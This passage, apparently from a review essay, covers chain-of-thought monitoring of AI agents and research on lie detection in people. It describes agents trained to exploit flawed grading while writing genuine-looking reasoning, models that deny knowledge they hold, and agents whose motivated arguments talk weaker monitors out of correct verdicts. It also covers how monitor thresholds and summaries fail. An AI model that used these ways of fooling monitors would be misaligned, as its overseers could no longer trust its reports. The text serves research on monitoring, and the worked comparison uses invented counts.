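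Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put this argument into a formula. They call the prompt X, the agent's chain of thought Z, its output O, and the property that the monitor is looking for Y. The gain δ is the difference in accuracy between the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the chain of thought and the best possible monitor that reads the prompt alone:

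0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

The term I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the prompt. If the chain of thought adds no information about Y, the term is zero and there is no gain. The upper limit on the gain is loose. In the example of the 100 agents, the mutual information is about 0.17 nats (units based on natural logarithms), so the limit is 58 percentage points, but the actual gain is 7.

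A chain of thought can also reveal a lot about the output and still be useless to the monitor. Anwar and colleagues split its information about the output into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

An agent's reasoning might reveal which sorting method its code will use without revealing whether the code will cheat, which is what the monitor needs to know. Monitors therefore may not be able to rely on the chain of thought even when an agent needs it to complete a task. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports such failures in experiments that tested only harmless behaviours.

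The framework assumes that Y depends only on the prompt and the output. That suits judging whether code cheats, which a perfect judge could do without any chain of thought, but not judging whether an agent lied, which also depends on what the agent believed. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not cover properties of the agent itself. The agent's chain of thought may therefore be more useful for detecting deception than the framework implies. It can also help a monitor detect cheating, because an admission in plain English is easier to notice than a trick buried in a long program.

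### How real monitors fall short

No real monitor is an ideal reader. Anwar and colleagues trace its loss of accuracy to two sources:

loss of accuracy ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

The information gap is large when the monitor misreads the chain of thought and so predicts the agent's output badly. The elicitation error is large when the monitor would misjudge the output even if it could see it, for instance because it uses a poor definition of cheating. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to matter more with current models, which are not good at hiding meaning in coded language. Their example is a monitor distracted by misleading justifications.

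They also list extra computation as a way to reduce the elicitation error, so in theory reasoning can help a monitor. Whether it does depends on what the monitor writes. When GPT-4o invented a rule that all valid letter strings have seven letters, it used more computation and reached a worse judgement.

The agent's reasoning can also become less informative without anyone intending it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on hard mathematics problems, with grading deliberately flawed so that any negative number counted as correct. The basic version of the training did not penalise anything the model wrote in its chain of thought. The model still learned to write reasoning that looked genuine, with correct intermediate steps, and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. The accuracy of a monitor reading the reasoning dropped sharply.

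After the agent had similar training on coding problems, another model rated its reasoning from 0 to 4. The reasoning scored 4.0 for how easily a person could follow it but 0.8 for how fully it explained the answer. Clarity is therefore a poor guide to whether a chain of thought is complete, and a monitor that treats it as a sign of honesty will make mistakes.

Some monitors will see only a summary of the chain of thought, because a developer may not release the original. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that a summary can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was and can leave out hesitations, changes of direction and self-corrections. A monitor might use these to judge how sure the agent was of its claims. The paper's experiments covered only original chains of thought, so how much summaries harm monitoring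 is an open question.

### When the monitor reasons longer

The 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* left to future work the question of whether monitors improve when they use more computation while judging.

Even if reasoning raises a monitor's average accuracy, it may do harm where lies are rare. The monitor then has to keep false alarms very rare too, so it should be judged by how many deceptive reports it catches at a strict threshold. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured detection at strict thresholds on two related tasks. Models had to recognise unsafe requests and responses in one, and hallucinations in the other, which here meant answers that the documents supplied with a question did not support. The models gave verdicts with and without reasoning first, and were scored using the probability they assigned to the word "unsafe" or "fail".

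Reasoning usually raised accuracy, by up to 11 points for the fine-tuned models. But when Chegini and colleagues set the threshold so that models wrongly flagged at most 1% of acceptable texts, the models usually caught fewer bad ones with reasoning than without. The table shows the share of bad texts caught at that threshold, including two exceptions.

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
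| Llama 3 8B trained on safety, unsafe texts | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| QwQ-32B, unsafe texts | 16.8% | 30.6% |
| QwQ-32B, unsafe texts, scored by the confidence it stated in words | 15.5% | 10.0% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucinations in answers about Covid research | 70.6% | 26.6% |

Suppose a monitor with the Llama model's detection and false-alarm rates reads 10,000 honest reports and 100 deceptive ones. At its default threshold with reasoning, it catches 77 of the deceptive reports but raises about 1,530 false alarms. If its users can investigate only 100 false alarms, it catches 14 deceptive reports with reasoning and 40 without.

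The cause seems to be that reasoning makes models overconfident. In one example, a model's estimate of the chance that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Averaged over many false alarms, the probability rose steadily as the model wrote. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned model gave more moderate scores, and its mistakes tended to have less extreme scores than its correct verdicts. With reasoning, both clustered near 0 and 1, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the confident mistakes also excludes many correct verdicts.

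A shifted threshold is easy to correct, as noted earlier, but only if the monitor's scores still separate strong cases from weak ones. Reasoning can remove much of that separation at the extreme end, even while it improves the overall ranking of texts.

Part of the loss may come from how Chegini and colleagues calculated the scores. Once a model has written a paragraph concluding that a text is unsafe, the word "unsafe" is almost certain to follow, whether the evidence was strong or weak. Its probability then mostly reflects how clearly the paragraph stated its conclusion. The results for QwQ-32B support this explanation, because reasoning helped when the score was the model's stated confidence. However, stated confidence, with or without reasoning, did worse than the original score without reasoning.

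The size of Llama's gap also seems to come largely from its fine-tuning. Chegini and colleagues report that fine-tuning lowered its catch rate at the strict threshold by 15.7% with reasoning and raised it by 8.2% without. If these are percentage points, the original model did almost as well with reasoning (about 30% caught) as without (about 32%).

The largest of these models had 70 billion parameters, and none of the texts came from deceptive agents. Reasoning can also help greatly at a strict threshold when a model has something to check, as it did with the answers about Covid research. There QwQ-32B had the source documents and wrongly flagged only 2.4% of correct answers, even at its default threshold. A monitor is in a similar position if it can compare an agent's report with a log of its actions, but not if it has only the report.

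In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested judges on lies told by AI models. They asked open models questions neutrally to find out what the models believed, then pressured them to say something else, for example by having them play a company spokesperson. The models then judged transcripts of the resulting answers. The models did worse when asked "Did you lie?" than when asked whether the AI in the transcript had lied.

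The third-person prompts let the judge write a rationale before its score, while the simplest "Did you lie?" prompt allowed only a one-letter answer. The prompts also differed in point of view, material shown and form of answer, so any apparent benefit of reasoning could come from those differences instead. Model size also mattered a great deal. Qwen3-235B reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, while Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the prompt and the kind of lie.

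Hopkins and colleagues also trained Gemma models to answer with one letter and no reasoning. The models' AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies they had trained on, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, often worse than a larger model with no special training. The study did not include a detector trained to reason, so it is unknown whether one would do better on new kinds of lies. The labels were also uncertain, since GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them when it reviewed them with full information.

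### Lies that the agent's reasoning gives away

Reading an agent's chain of thought can help a monitor much more than reasoning for longer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that a monitor that read the chain of thought could be far more effective at catching agents that cheated on coding tasks than one that saw only actions and outputs. This worked even when the monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the agent, o3-mini. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) likewise suggests that chains of thought may make cheating and hidden goals easier to detect.

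The most detailed evidence about lies comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four detectors. One was a monitor, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the whole conversation, including the chain of thought but not any hidden instructions to lie. It rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as an accusation. The other three did not read the reasoning as text:

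- The Apollo probe is a simple classifier that looks for signs of deception in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied and examines the activations as it answers yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie, and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.

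In the first test, researchers prompted 31 open models to lie or be honest about trivia. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as a sign that it knew the truth. All four detectors tended to be more accurate when judging more capable models, with correlations between accuracy and capability ranging from 0.41 to 0.71.

The second test used 13 models that the researchers had trained to hide something. One kind treated the user as a woman when gender was relevant, such as when choosing the form of a French verb. If the user asked it about their gender, it wrote in its chain of thought that it should deny knowing, then replied that it had no information. A truthful model would give the same reply, so a monitor that read only the reply would have almost no evidence of the deception.

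On these trained lies, the chain-of-thought monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of truths recognised, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the median results for the other detectors, with the score on prompted lies first:

| | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85, 0.52 | 0.91, 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81, 0.65 | 0.87, 0.75 |
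| Unrelated questions | 0.85, 0.50 | 0.93, 0.62 |

The collapse in balanced accuracy comes partly from the thresholds. The Apollo probe's score of 0.52 is barely above chance, but its AUC of 0.75 is the same as the Did-You-Lie probe's. Cooney and colleagues set the threshold of each of these detectors to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, which evidently worked poorly for the trained lies. The gap between 0.82 and 0.52 therefore exaggerates how much more the chain of thought revealed than the activations did.

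Cooney and colleagues point out that the design of their test also favoured the chain-of-thought monitor. To be sure that a model was lying rather than mistaken, they looked for its real belief in its chain of thought and discarded responses where the belief did not clearly appear. The monitor then read the same chains of thought. The result shows that a monitor can use such evidence when it is present, but not how often a deceptive agent would leave it. The researchers had not told the models to keep incriminating remarks out of their reasoning, and they did not report how the same monitor performed without the chain of thought.

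Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, chose their cases in almost the opposite way. They gave small models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had influenced it, whatever the model wrote in its chain of thought. They then kept only the cases in which the model never mentioned the hint in its chain of thought. The task was to distinguish models that had switched because of the hint from models that would have chosen the same answer anyway.

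A probe applied to the model's activations before it had written anything did about as well as a monitor, GPT-5-nano, that read the finished chain of thought. A probe applied at the end did better than the monitor. The comparison favoured the probes, because they had been trained on thousands of labelled examples with the same kinds of hints and GPT-5-nano is a small model.

These results are compatible with those of Cooney and colleagues, because one study kept the chains of thought that stated the hidden belief and the other removed those that mentioned the hidden influence. Together they suggest that how much a monitor gains from reading an agent's reasoning depends mostly on whether the agent writes down what it is hiding. Neither study shows how often agents do this in ordinary use.

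### When the agent's reasoning talks the monitor out of a correct verdict

Reading an agent's chain of thought can also make a monitor's judgments worse. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied motivated reasoning, in which someone starts from the conclusion they want and looks for arguments to support it. They trained Llama 3 8B to behave in a particular way, such as recommending an immediate payoff over a larger one later, and then gave it a list of principles, which they called a constitution, that required the opposite.

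As training went on, the model followed the constitution less and argued more often that its choice satisfied the principles anyway. In one case, the constitution asked for the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate payoff, arguing in part that "I may not even need it in a year." In another setting, where Howe and Carroll had trained the model to comply with harmful requests, it concluded that writing a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry about racism.

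The monitor was Llama 3 8B without the extra training. It judged whether each response respected the constitution, once from the final answer alone and once with the chain of thought as well. Howe and Carroll counted the violations it caught from the answer alone but approved after reading the reasoning. The count rose during training in all five settings.

When they replaced the monitor with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable model that also reasoned before its verdict, the agent's reasoning misled it in at most two of about 60 cases, however long the agent had trained. This is encouraging for monitors that reason, but the two monitors also differed in ability, developer and training.

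The count could have risen even if the monitor's chance of being misled about any one violation had stayed the same, because the agent broke the constitution more often as training continued. Howe and Carroll also don't compare the count with the number of violations that the monitor missed from the answer alone but caught after reading the reasoning, so the overall effect of the chain of thought is unclear. They ran each experiment once, with about 60 test questions per setting.

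Still, the failure is serious for companies that use small models as monitors to save money. A common plan is to have a cheap monitor read everything and pass doubtful cases to a better one. But if an argument has convinced the cheap monitor, that monitor is unlikely to mark the case as doubtful and pass it on.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the chain of thought misrepresents how the model reached its answer. An agent could faithfully write down a biased argument that it accepts. It would not be lying by the traditional definition, but the monitor would still reach the wrong verdict.

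### Why the same habit can help and hurt

Reading the agent's reasoning changes the monitor's verdicts in two ways: it exposes some violations that the output hides, and it excuses some that the output reveals. The balance depends on how much the output reveals in the first place. Suppose the chain of thought exposes 30% of the violations that the monitor would otherwise miss and talks it out of 20% of those it would otherwise catch. Out of 100 violations:

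| | Output reveals little | Output reveals a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Caught from the output alone | 20 | 90 |
| Newly caught | +24 | +3 |
| Newly missed | −4 | −18 |
| Caught with the chain of thought | 40 | 75 |

With the same two rates, reading the reasoning doubles the number caught in one case and lowers it by a sixth in the other. This may explain much of the difference between the studies. Cooney and colleagues used lies that were invisible in the reply, so reading the reasoning could not lower the number caught by much. In Howe and Carroll's settings, the violation was in the final answer, which a monitor could compare with the constitution. False alarms also matter in practice, since an honest agent's reasoning can clear it of suspicion or make it look guilty.

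Lies are usually closer to the first case, because a well-told lie looks like an honest statement, while cheating that leaves traces in code is closer to the second. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that current monitors often perform better when they see less of an agent's reasoning and actions.

### Checking the argument or checking the answer

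A monitor gets the full benefit of an agent's reasoning only if it can tell good reasoning from bad. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* using physics, where experts can identify the wrong step in an argument. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote step-by-step solutions to 79 very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a mistake in the reasoning. Those 24 most resemble a deceptive agent's work, because only the reasoning shows that something is wrong.

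Eight monitors then looked for errors. With only the question and the solution, their balanced accuracy averaged 0.64. When the prompt also included the correct answer, described as certain, the average rose to 0.80. Almost all of the improvement came from solutions with wrong answers, where a monitor could see that the two answers differed. On the 24 solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, the monitors caught slightly fewer errors than they had without the correct answer, a difference that could be due to chance.

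The researchers next gave seven of the monitors false information while leaving the solutions unchanged. When the prompt presented a solution's wrong answer as correct, the share of these flawed solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. The monitors had been able to find many of the mistakes without an answer, but stopped reporting them when the prompt presented the wrong answer as correct.

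Conversely, when the prompt certified a wrong answer as correct, the monitors flagged 58 percentage points more of the sound solutions. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they placed the supposed error at a step in the middle of the reasoning, not at the final answer. They were finding fault with correct steps to fit the answer they had been given. A user could easily mistake such specific criticism for the result of careful checking.

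Even an ideal reader could make the same mistakes if it believed a false assurance of correctness. More information is guaranteed not to hurt only if the reader knows how far to trust each piece of it. Yeadon and colleagues' prompts presented the answer as known to be correct, so some deference was reasonable, though the prompts also warned that a correct answer does not prove that the reasoning is sound. An agent's own claim to have checked its work should carry less weight than such a prompt. A closer parallel is a monitor that has reason to trust the test results or reference answer it receives, even though the agent could alter them.

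Physics mistakes are honest errors, so a monitor could do badly here and still recognise an agent's plan to deceive. The mistakes were also hard for everyone to find. The physicists and a separate panel of AI models agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. But the monitors' behaviour suggests that they may scrutinise a chain of thought much less when its conclusion seems plausible than when it seems suspicious, and a deceptive agent's reasoning is more likely to end in a plausible conclusion.

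## Which ways of reasoning improve lie detection, and how can the effect be tested?

In the experiments that have most improved people's lie detection, researchers told judges what to look at or gave them facts to check a statement against, rather than telling them to think more or less.

### One cue and a rule

Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, had some judges rate only how detailed a statement was. Truth-tellers can report details from memory, but liars have to invent them, and any invented detail could expose the lie. Most of the statements came from students in Amsterdam. The liars had just staged the theft of an exam and claimed to have been on campus for ordinary reasons, while the truth-tellers described what they had really done there.

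| Study | Judges | Rating one good cue | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 0.89 (checkable details) | 0.10 (any cues they liked) |
| 2 and 3 combined | 338 | 1.11 (detail), 1.05 (checkable details) | 0.06 (any cues they liked) |
| 4 | 192 | 0.75 | 0.01 (any cues they liked) |
| 5 | 150 | 0.97 if told that some statements were lies, 1.02 if not | None |
| 6 | 4 interviewers, 44 interviewees | 79% correct | None |
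| 7 | 171 | 1.73 | 0.21 (averted eyes) |
| 8 | 146 | 58.9% correct | 54.3% correct (four cues) |
| 9 | 405 | 66.4% correct | 59.1% correct (four cues) |

The figures that are not percentages are effect sizes, and they are less impressive than they look. Each is the average gap between a judge's ratings of truths and lies, divided by how much that gap varied from judge to judge. It measures how reliably judges rated truths higher than lies and is not a d-prime for single statements. When Verschuere and colleagues averaged all the ratings of each statement in Studies 2 and 3, detail ratings had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.72, compared with 0.53 to 0.61 for free judgements.

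Study 6 is the closest to real use. Interviewers rated detail from 0 to 10 straight after each interview, and a rating of 6 or more counted as "truthful". This rule correctly classified 21 of 23 truth-tellers and 14 of 21 liars.

Rating detail is explicit, conscious analysis, so these results count against the idea that conscious analysis is harmful in itself. But narrowing the analysis to one cue is not enough, because judges in Study 7 who concentrated on averted eyes learned almost nothing about who was lying. Most people would not choose the right cue unprompted. When Bogaard and colleagues surveyed people's beliefs, 35% thought liars give less detail, 37% thought they give more and 27% saw no difference.

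The evidence that one cue beats several is weaker. In Studies 8 and 9, the comparison group rated detail too, along with emotion, unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. The extra cues seemed to lower accuracy, as the calculation about diluting a useful cue would predict. But Study 9 also gave the single-cue group an explicit rule for turning the rating into a verdict. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people and separated the two changes:

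| Instructions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detail only, with a rule for the verdict | 67.0% |
| Four cues | 64.2% |
| Detail only, without a rule | 62.4% |

Without the rule, judges who rated only detail did slightly worse than judges who rated four things. With it, they did slightly better, but the data were only 1.23 times as probable if that advantage was real as if it was not. The rule seems to have helped more than ignoring the other cues did. This fits Hartwig and Bond's estimate that people would gain more from applying their current cue weights consistently than from adopting better ones.

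Two other experiments suggest that judges go wrong mainly when they turn their observations into a verdict. Verschuere and colleagues describe one in which people rated statements on 11 cues. The participants correctly rated the truthful statements as more detailed, but their final verdicts were no better than chance. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, describe an algorithm that classified people's accounts of their plans for the coming week with 69% accuracy. When human judges could adjust or overrule it, accuracy fell to chance. A monitoring team could therefore try having a language model rate a few features and combining the ratings with a fixed formula, instead of letting the model reason its way to a verdict.

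The Amsterdam results may not apply to a judge with a single statement. Most of the judges read between 8 and 16 statements, so they could learn what counted as detailed in that set. Brennen and Magnussen point out that an investigator usually has one statement and nothing to compare it with, and they recommend analysing only each judge's first verdict. A fixed cut-off may also not work for other sets of statements. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, observers of a true account rated its detail at 7.07 on average, and observers of a false one rated it at 5.96. If the scales are comparable, a cut-off of 6 would classify about half of those lies as true.

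### When the speaker's behaviour misleads

Most judges in the Amsterdam studies read text. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, tested whether the detail rule still works when judges can see the speaker. In their first study, 109 people judged 12 statements as text or video. Those who used the rule were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for those who judged freely. Watching instead of reading made no clear difference.

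The next two studies, with 88 and 143 participants, used videos chosen to mislead. The truth-tellers looked away from the interviewer 80% of the time on average and the liars only 29%, the reverse of what most people expect. In the comparison videos, the two groups looked away equally often.

| Accuracy | Detail rule | Free judgement | Eye-contact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second study, ordinary videos | 83.5% | 57.1% | Not tested |
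| Second study, misleading videos | 59.5% | 56.8% | Not tested |
| Third study, ordinary videos | 79.3% | About 58% | 52.2% |
| Third study, misleading videos | 68.0% | 39.4% | 19.0% |

The detail rule lost its advantage in the second study but kept a large one in the third. Lob and colleagues conclude that the rule offers partial protection against misleading behaviour.

The rule may have done worse on the misleading videos partly because the truths and lies in that set differed less in detail, and not only because of eye contact. The original interviewers had rated the detail of the truthful statements at 6.5 and the lies at 4.5, compared with 7.0 and 3.0 in the ordinary set. Each set had only four truths and four lies, so a single unusually detailed liar could have lowered accuracy considerably.

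The method makes errors easier to trace. Judges followed the rule in 92% to 97% of cases in the last two studies, so nearly all their mistakes must have come from the detail ratings. Mistakes can seldom be traced this way from a free-form explanation.

### Can liars beat the rule?

Once liars know that judges reward detail, they can supply more of it. Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that liars with more at stake may do this. Vrij, Fisher and Leal (2022), in *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*, accept that total detail appears to be the most diagnostic verbal cue, but consider it impractical, partly because an interviewer can't count details as someone speaks. Honest people also differ in how much detail they give. *Veracity Judgments Based on Complications* notes that a talkative witness will give more detail than a quiet one about the same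 event. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, writes that he has no visual memory, so he cannot honestly give a visually detailed account of something he saw.

Checkable details are harder to fake safely. An investigator can check a suspect's claim to have been on the number 25 bus more easily than a claim to have been alone in her kitchen. In *The verifiability approach*, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher collected written statements from 44 mock criminals and 43 innocent people, and told half of them beforehand that checkability would matter. According to the paper's subtitle, the warning made it easier to tell the groups apart. Truth-tellers can respond to such a warning by naming a witness or producing a receipt, but liars who do the same risk being caught.

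In *The verifiability approach to deception detection* (2021), Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues set out to replicate the version with the warning. Judges in Amsterdam later read 64 of the project's statements, in which truths contained an average of 8.3 checkable details and lies 3.5. Brennen and Magnussen are more cautious about the wider literature, because the method's inventors co-wrote many of the studies with the largest effects.

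None of this shows what happens when liars know that they will be judged on detail alone. The liars in Verschuere and colleagues' live interviews expected their statements to be checked, had ten minutes to prepare and could earn a reward for being believed, but they did not know that the interviewer would use this rule.

The objection is more serious for AI agents. A language model can easily produce any amount of plausible detail, and it does not have to remember a false story if the text stays in its input. The amount of detail in an agent's report is therefore likely to be a poor sign of honesty, though checkable details may still be useful if someone checks them.

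### Facts to check against

Levine distinguishes counting details from understanding them. Counting treats every detail alike, whereas a judge who understands a detail can ask whether it makes sense and fits what else is known, which takes background knowledge. Levine's example is a study reporting that people detect lies with 36% accuracy. Recognizing that this low figure is also suspicious requires knowing the literature. It is three standard deviations below the average of earlier studies, and few mechanisms could push accuracy below chance.

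Blair, Levine and Shaw tested the value of such knowledge in ten studies, published in 2010 as *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy*. Judges who had some meaningful information about the situation did significantly better than chance, and better than decades of earlier research would suggest. In all but one of the studies, only that information varied, so differences in how well people lied cannot explain the gain. *Putting the detective work in lie detection* (Social Science Space, 2015) reports Levine's figure of up to 75% accuracy with useful context. It also describes a 2001 study in which students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus.

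In the ten studies, accuracy rose while the speakers' behaviour stayed the same, so the improvement came from what judges knew about the situation. Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010) presents the studies as support for the Reid Technique, a police interview method, but they do not support reading the method's visual signs, which made Kassin and Fong's observers less accurate.

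Checking statements against known facts helps because a contradiction can be much stronger evidence of lying than any cue in the speaker's manner. In Verschuere and colleagues' live interviews, 67% of liars and 9% of truth-tellers scored below 6 for detail, so a low score was about 7.7 times as common among liars. If only one speaker in 100 is lying, someone with a low score has a 7% chance of being a liar. If 40% of lies contradicted a reliable record, compared with 0.4% of honest statements, a contradiction would be 100 times as common among liars. At the same rate of lying, a speaker who contradicted the record would have a 50% chance of being a liar.

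Finding a contradiction often takes several steps. If a suspect says she caught the number 25 bus at 8:40 and reached work by nine, a judge may have to combine a timetable, a roadworks notice and the time on a door pass. No single document shows that the story is false, and it might seem believable at first. Reasoning in words suits this task because each step is short and a reader can check it against the documents.

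Comparing a statement with outside facts also seems to work better than looking for contradictions within it. Levine cites a 2018 study by Blair, Reimer and Levine whose title refers to "the superiority of correspondence over coherence", where correspondence means agreement with outside evidence and coherence means agreement within the story. A judge who has only the statement can check only its coherence, however long the judge reasons. Longer reasoning may therefore not help much unless the judge also has access to records.

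Interviewers still need to follow up on contradictions, because innocent suspects sometimes contradict the evidence too. Brennen and Magnussen note this in their review of experiments in which interviewers held back their evidence, as in the briefcase experiment.

### The form of a model's reasoning

For language models, the best-tested change is whether the explanation comes before or after the verdict. In experiments by Velutharambath and colleagues and by Miah and colleagues, putting the explanation first often made small models less accurate at judging deception, while the two larger models changed little. Those models are now old, and neither study varied the explanation's length.

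In a small trial, GPT-4 detected deception on the game shows slightly better when it used a checklist of four set questions about each exchange, but the difference could be due to chance. That checklist did not end in a fixed rule, and the human results give some reason to expect more from checklists that do.

Several short chains of thought could replace one long one, with the model's average score as the verdict. In the same game shows, taking the most common answer from several chains left GPT-4 no better than guessing. How much averaging can help depends on whether the chains make the same mistakes. Suppose the average scores for lies and truths are 1 unit apart. Each score also contains an error with variance s that every chain shares, such as a false belief about liars, and an error with variance u that is unique to the chain. With n chains:

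d′ = 1 / √(s + u/n)

If s and u are both 1, averaging five chains instead of one raises d-prime from 0.71 to 0.91, and accuracy on an even mix of lies and truths from 64% to 68%. If s is 1.8 and u is 0.2, the same change raises d-prime only to 0.74. Averaging makes a judge more consistent, but it doesn't correct a wrong rule that the judge applies every time.

The evidence on limiting how long models reason comes from tasks other than deception detection. Stopping Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens improved its answers about characters' beliefs, though perhaps only because the cap left room for an answer. Stopping image models once their answers had settled made them slightly less accurate. A team that wants to know how long its monitor should reason about possible lies will have to test this itself.

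### A test for a monitoring team

One test could use 400 reports written by AI agents, half deceptive and half honest. For half of each group, the monitor would also receive a log of the agent's actions, so it could check the report against facts. The honest reports should include some sincere mistakes. Otherwise a monitor could score well just by spotting false statements, without judging what the agent believed.

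1. **Use one model for every condition.** The team runs the same model with reasoning off and with short, medium and long budgets. The rest of the prompt stays the same, and it asks for signs of honesty as well as deception.
2. **Judge every report under all four conditions.** A model can start afresh each time, so it cannot remember its earlier verdict or learn from the other reports. The team assigns the order of the runs at random, in case the provider updates the model or its servers slow down partway through.
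3. **Collect graded scores.** The monitor rates each report from 0 to 100 several times, and the team averages the ratings. This reduces ties and makes it easier to set a strict threshold.
4. **Fix the false-alarm rate.** With a separate set of 1,000 honest reports with logs and 1,000 without, the team finds the threshold for each condition that flags 5% of each kind. It then applies those thresholds to the 400 test reports.
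5. **Record what the model actually did.** The team logs the length of each chain of thought and whether the output limit cut it off. It still compares the budgets it assigned, since sorting answers by their actual length would bring back the problem of confused models writing more.
6. **Choose the main comparison in advance.** With four conditions and two kinds of report, some difference will probably look impressive by chance.

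The fixed false-alarm rate matters because how well a method appears to work can depend heavily on the threshold chosen. Brennen and Magnussen show this for Criterion-Based Content Analysis, a widely used checklist. Even on an optimistic estimate of its power, catching 95% of lies would mean wrongly accusing 75% of truth-tellers, and limiting false accusations to 1% would mean catching fewer than 9% of lies.

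In a fifth condition, the monitor could check each claim in the report against the log, mark it as confirmed, contradicted or absent, and turn the marks into a score by a fixed rule. If this method did well and long free-form reasoning did badly, the problem would be what the monitor wrote rather than how much it wrote.

### A worked comparison

The counts below are invented. They compare results on the 200 deceptive reports with reasoning off and with long reasoning. The threshold in each condition is set to flag 5% of honest reports.

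| | Lies with a log | Lies without a log | All lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught both times | 40 | 22 | 62 |
| Caught only with reasoning off | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Caught only with long reasoning | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Missed both times | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| **Total caught with reasoning off** | 46 | 42 | 88 |
| **Total caught with long reasoning** | 64 | 30 | 94 |

Only the reports on which the two conditions disagree can show which is better. If reasoning made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either condition. McNemar's test checks whether the disagreements depart from that even split by more than chance would explain.

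Across all the lies, long reasoning is correct in 32 of the 58 disagreements. A split at least that uneven would happen about half the time by chance, so a team that looked only at the total would conclude that reasoning hardly matters.

The effect of long reasoning differs between the two kinds of report. With a log, the monitor has facts to check, and long reasoning is right in 24 of 30 disagreements. Chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 700 tries. Long reasoning also catches 18 more lies per 100 in these reports (95% confidence interval from 8 to 28 more). Without a log, it is wrong in 20 of 28 disagreements, a split that would happen by chance about 4% of the time, and it catches 12 fewer lies per 100 (from 22 fewer to 2 fewer).

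Judging the same reports in every condition makes the test much more sensitive. If the team had assigned each report to one of the four conditions, each condition would have had only 25 lies with a log. The standard error of the 18-point difference would have been about 14 points instead of 5, too large to distinguish the gain from chance.

The 200 honest reports can be used to check the thresholds. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about 10 of them should be flagged in each condition, and anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising. If 25 were flagged with long reasoning, its threshold would be too low for these reports, and the comparison would make long reasoning look better at detecting lies than it is.

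Cut-off answers could also change the conclusion. Suppose that 14 of the 100 lies without a log hit the output limit under long reasoning, and the team counted each as a miss. If a rerun with a higher limit caught 9 of them, long reasoning would catch 39 lies instead of 30, and its deficit would shrink from 12 to 3. The team should report both deficits, because the first describes the monitor as configured and the second describes the effect of reasoning.

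If the split held up, the team could turn on long reasoning only for reports that come with a log. On these counts, that policy would catch 106 of the 200 lies, compared with 88 if reasoning were always off and 94 if it were always on. The team would have chosen the policy after seeing the results, so it would need to test the policy on new reports to find out how much of the gain is real.
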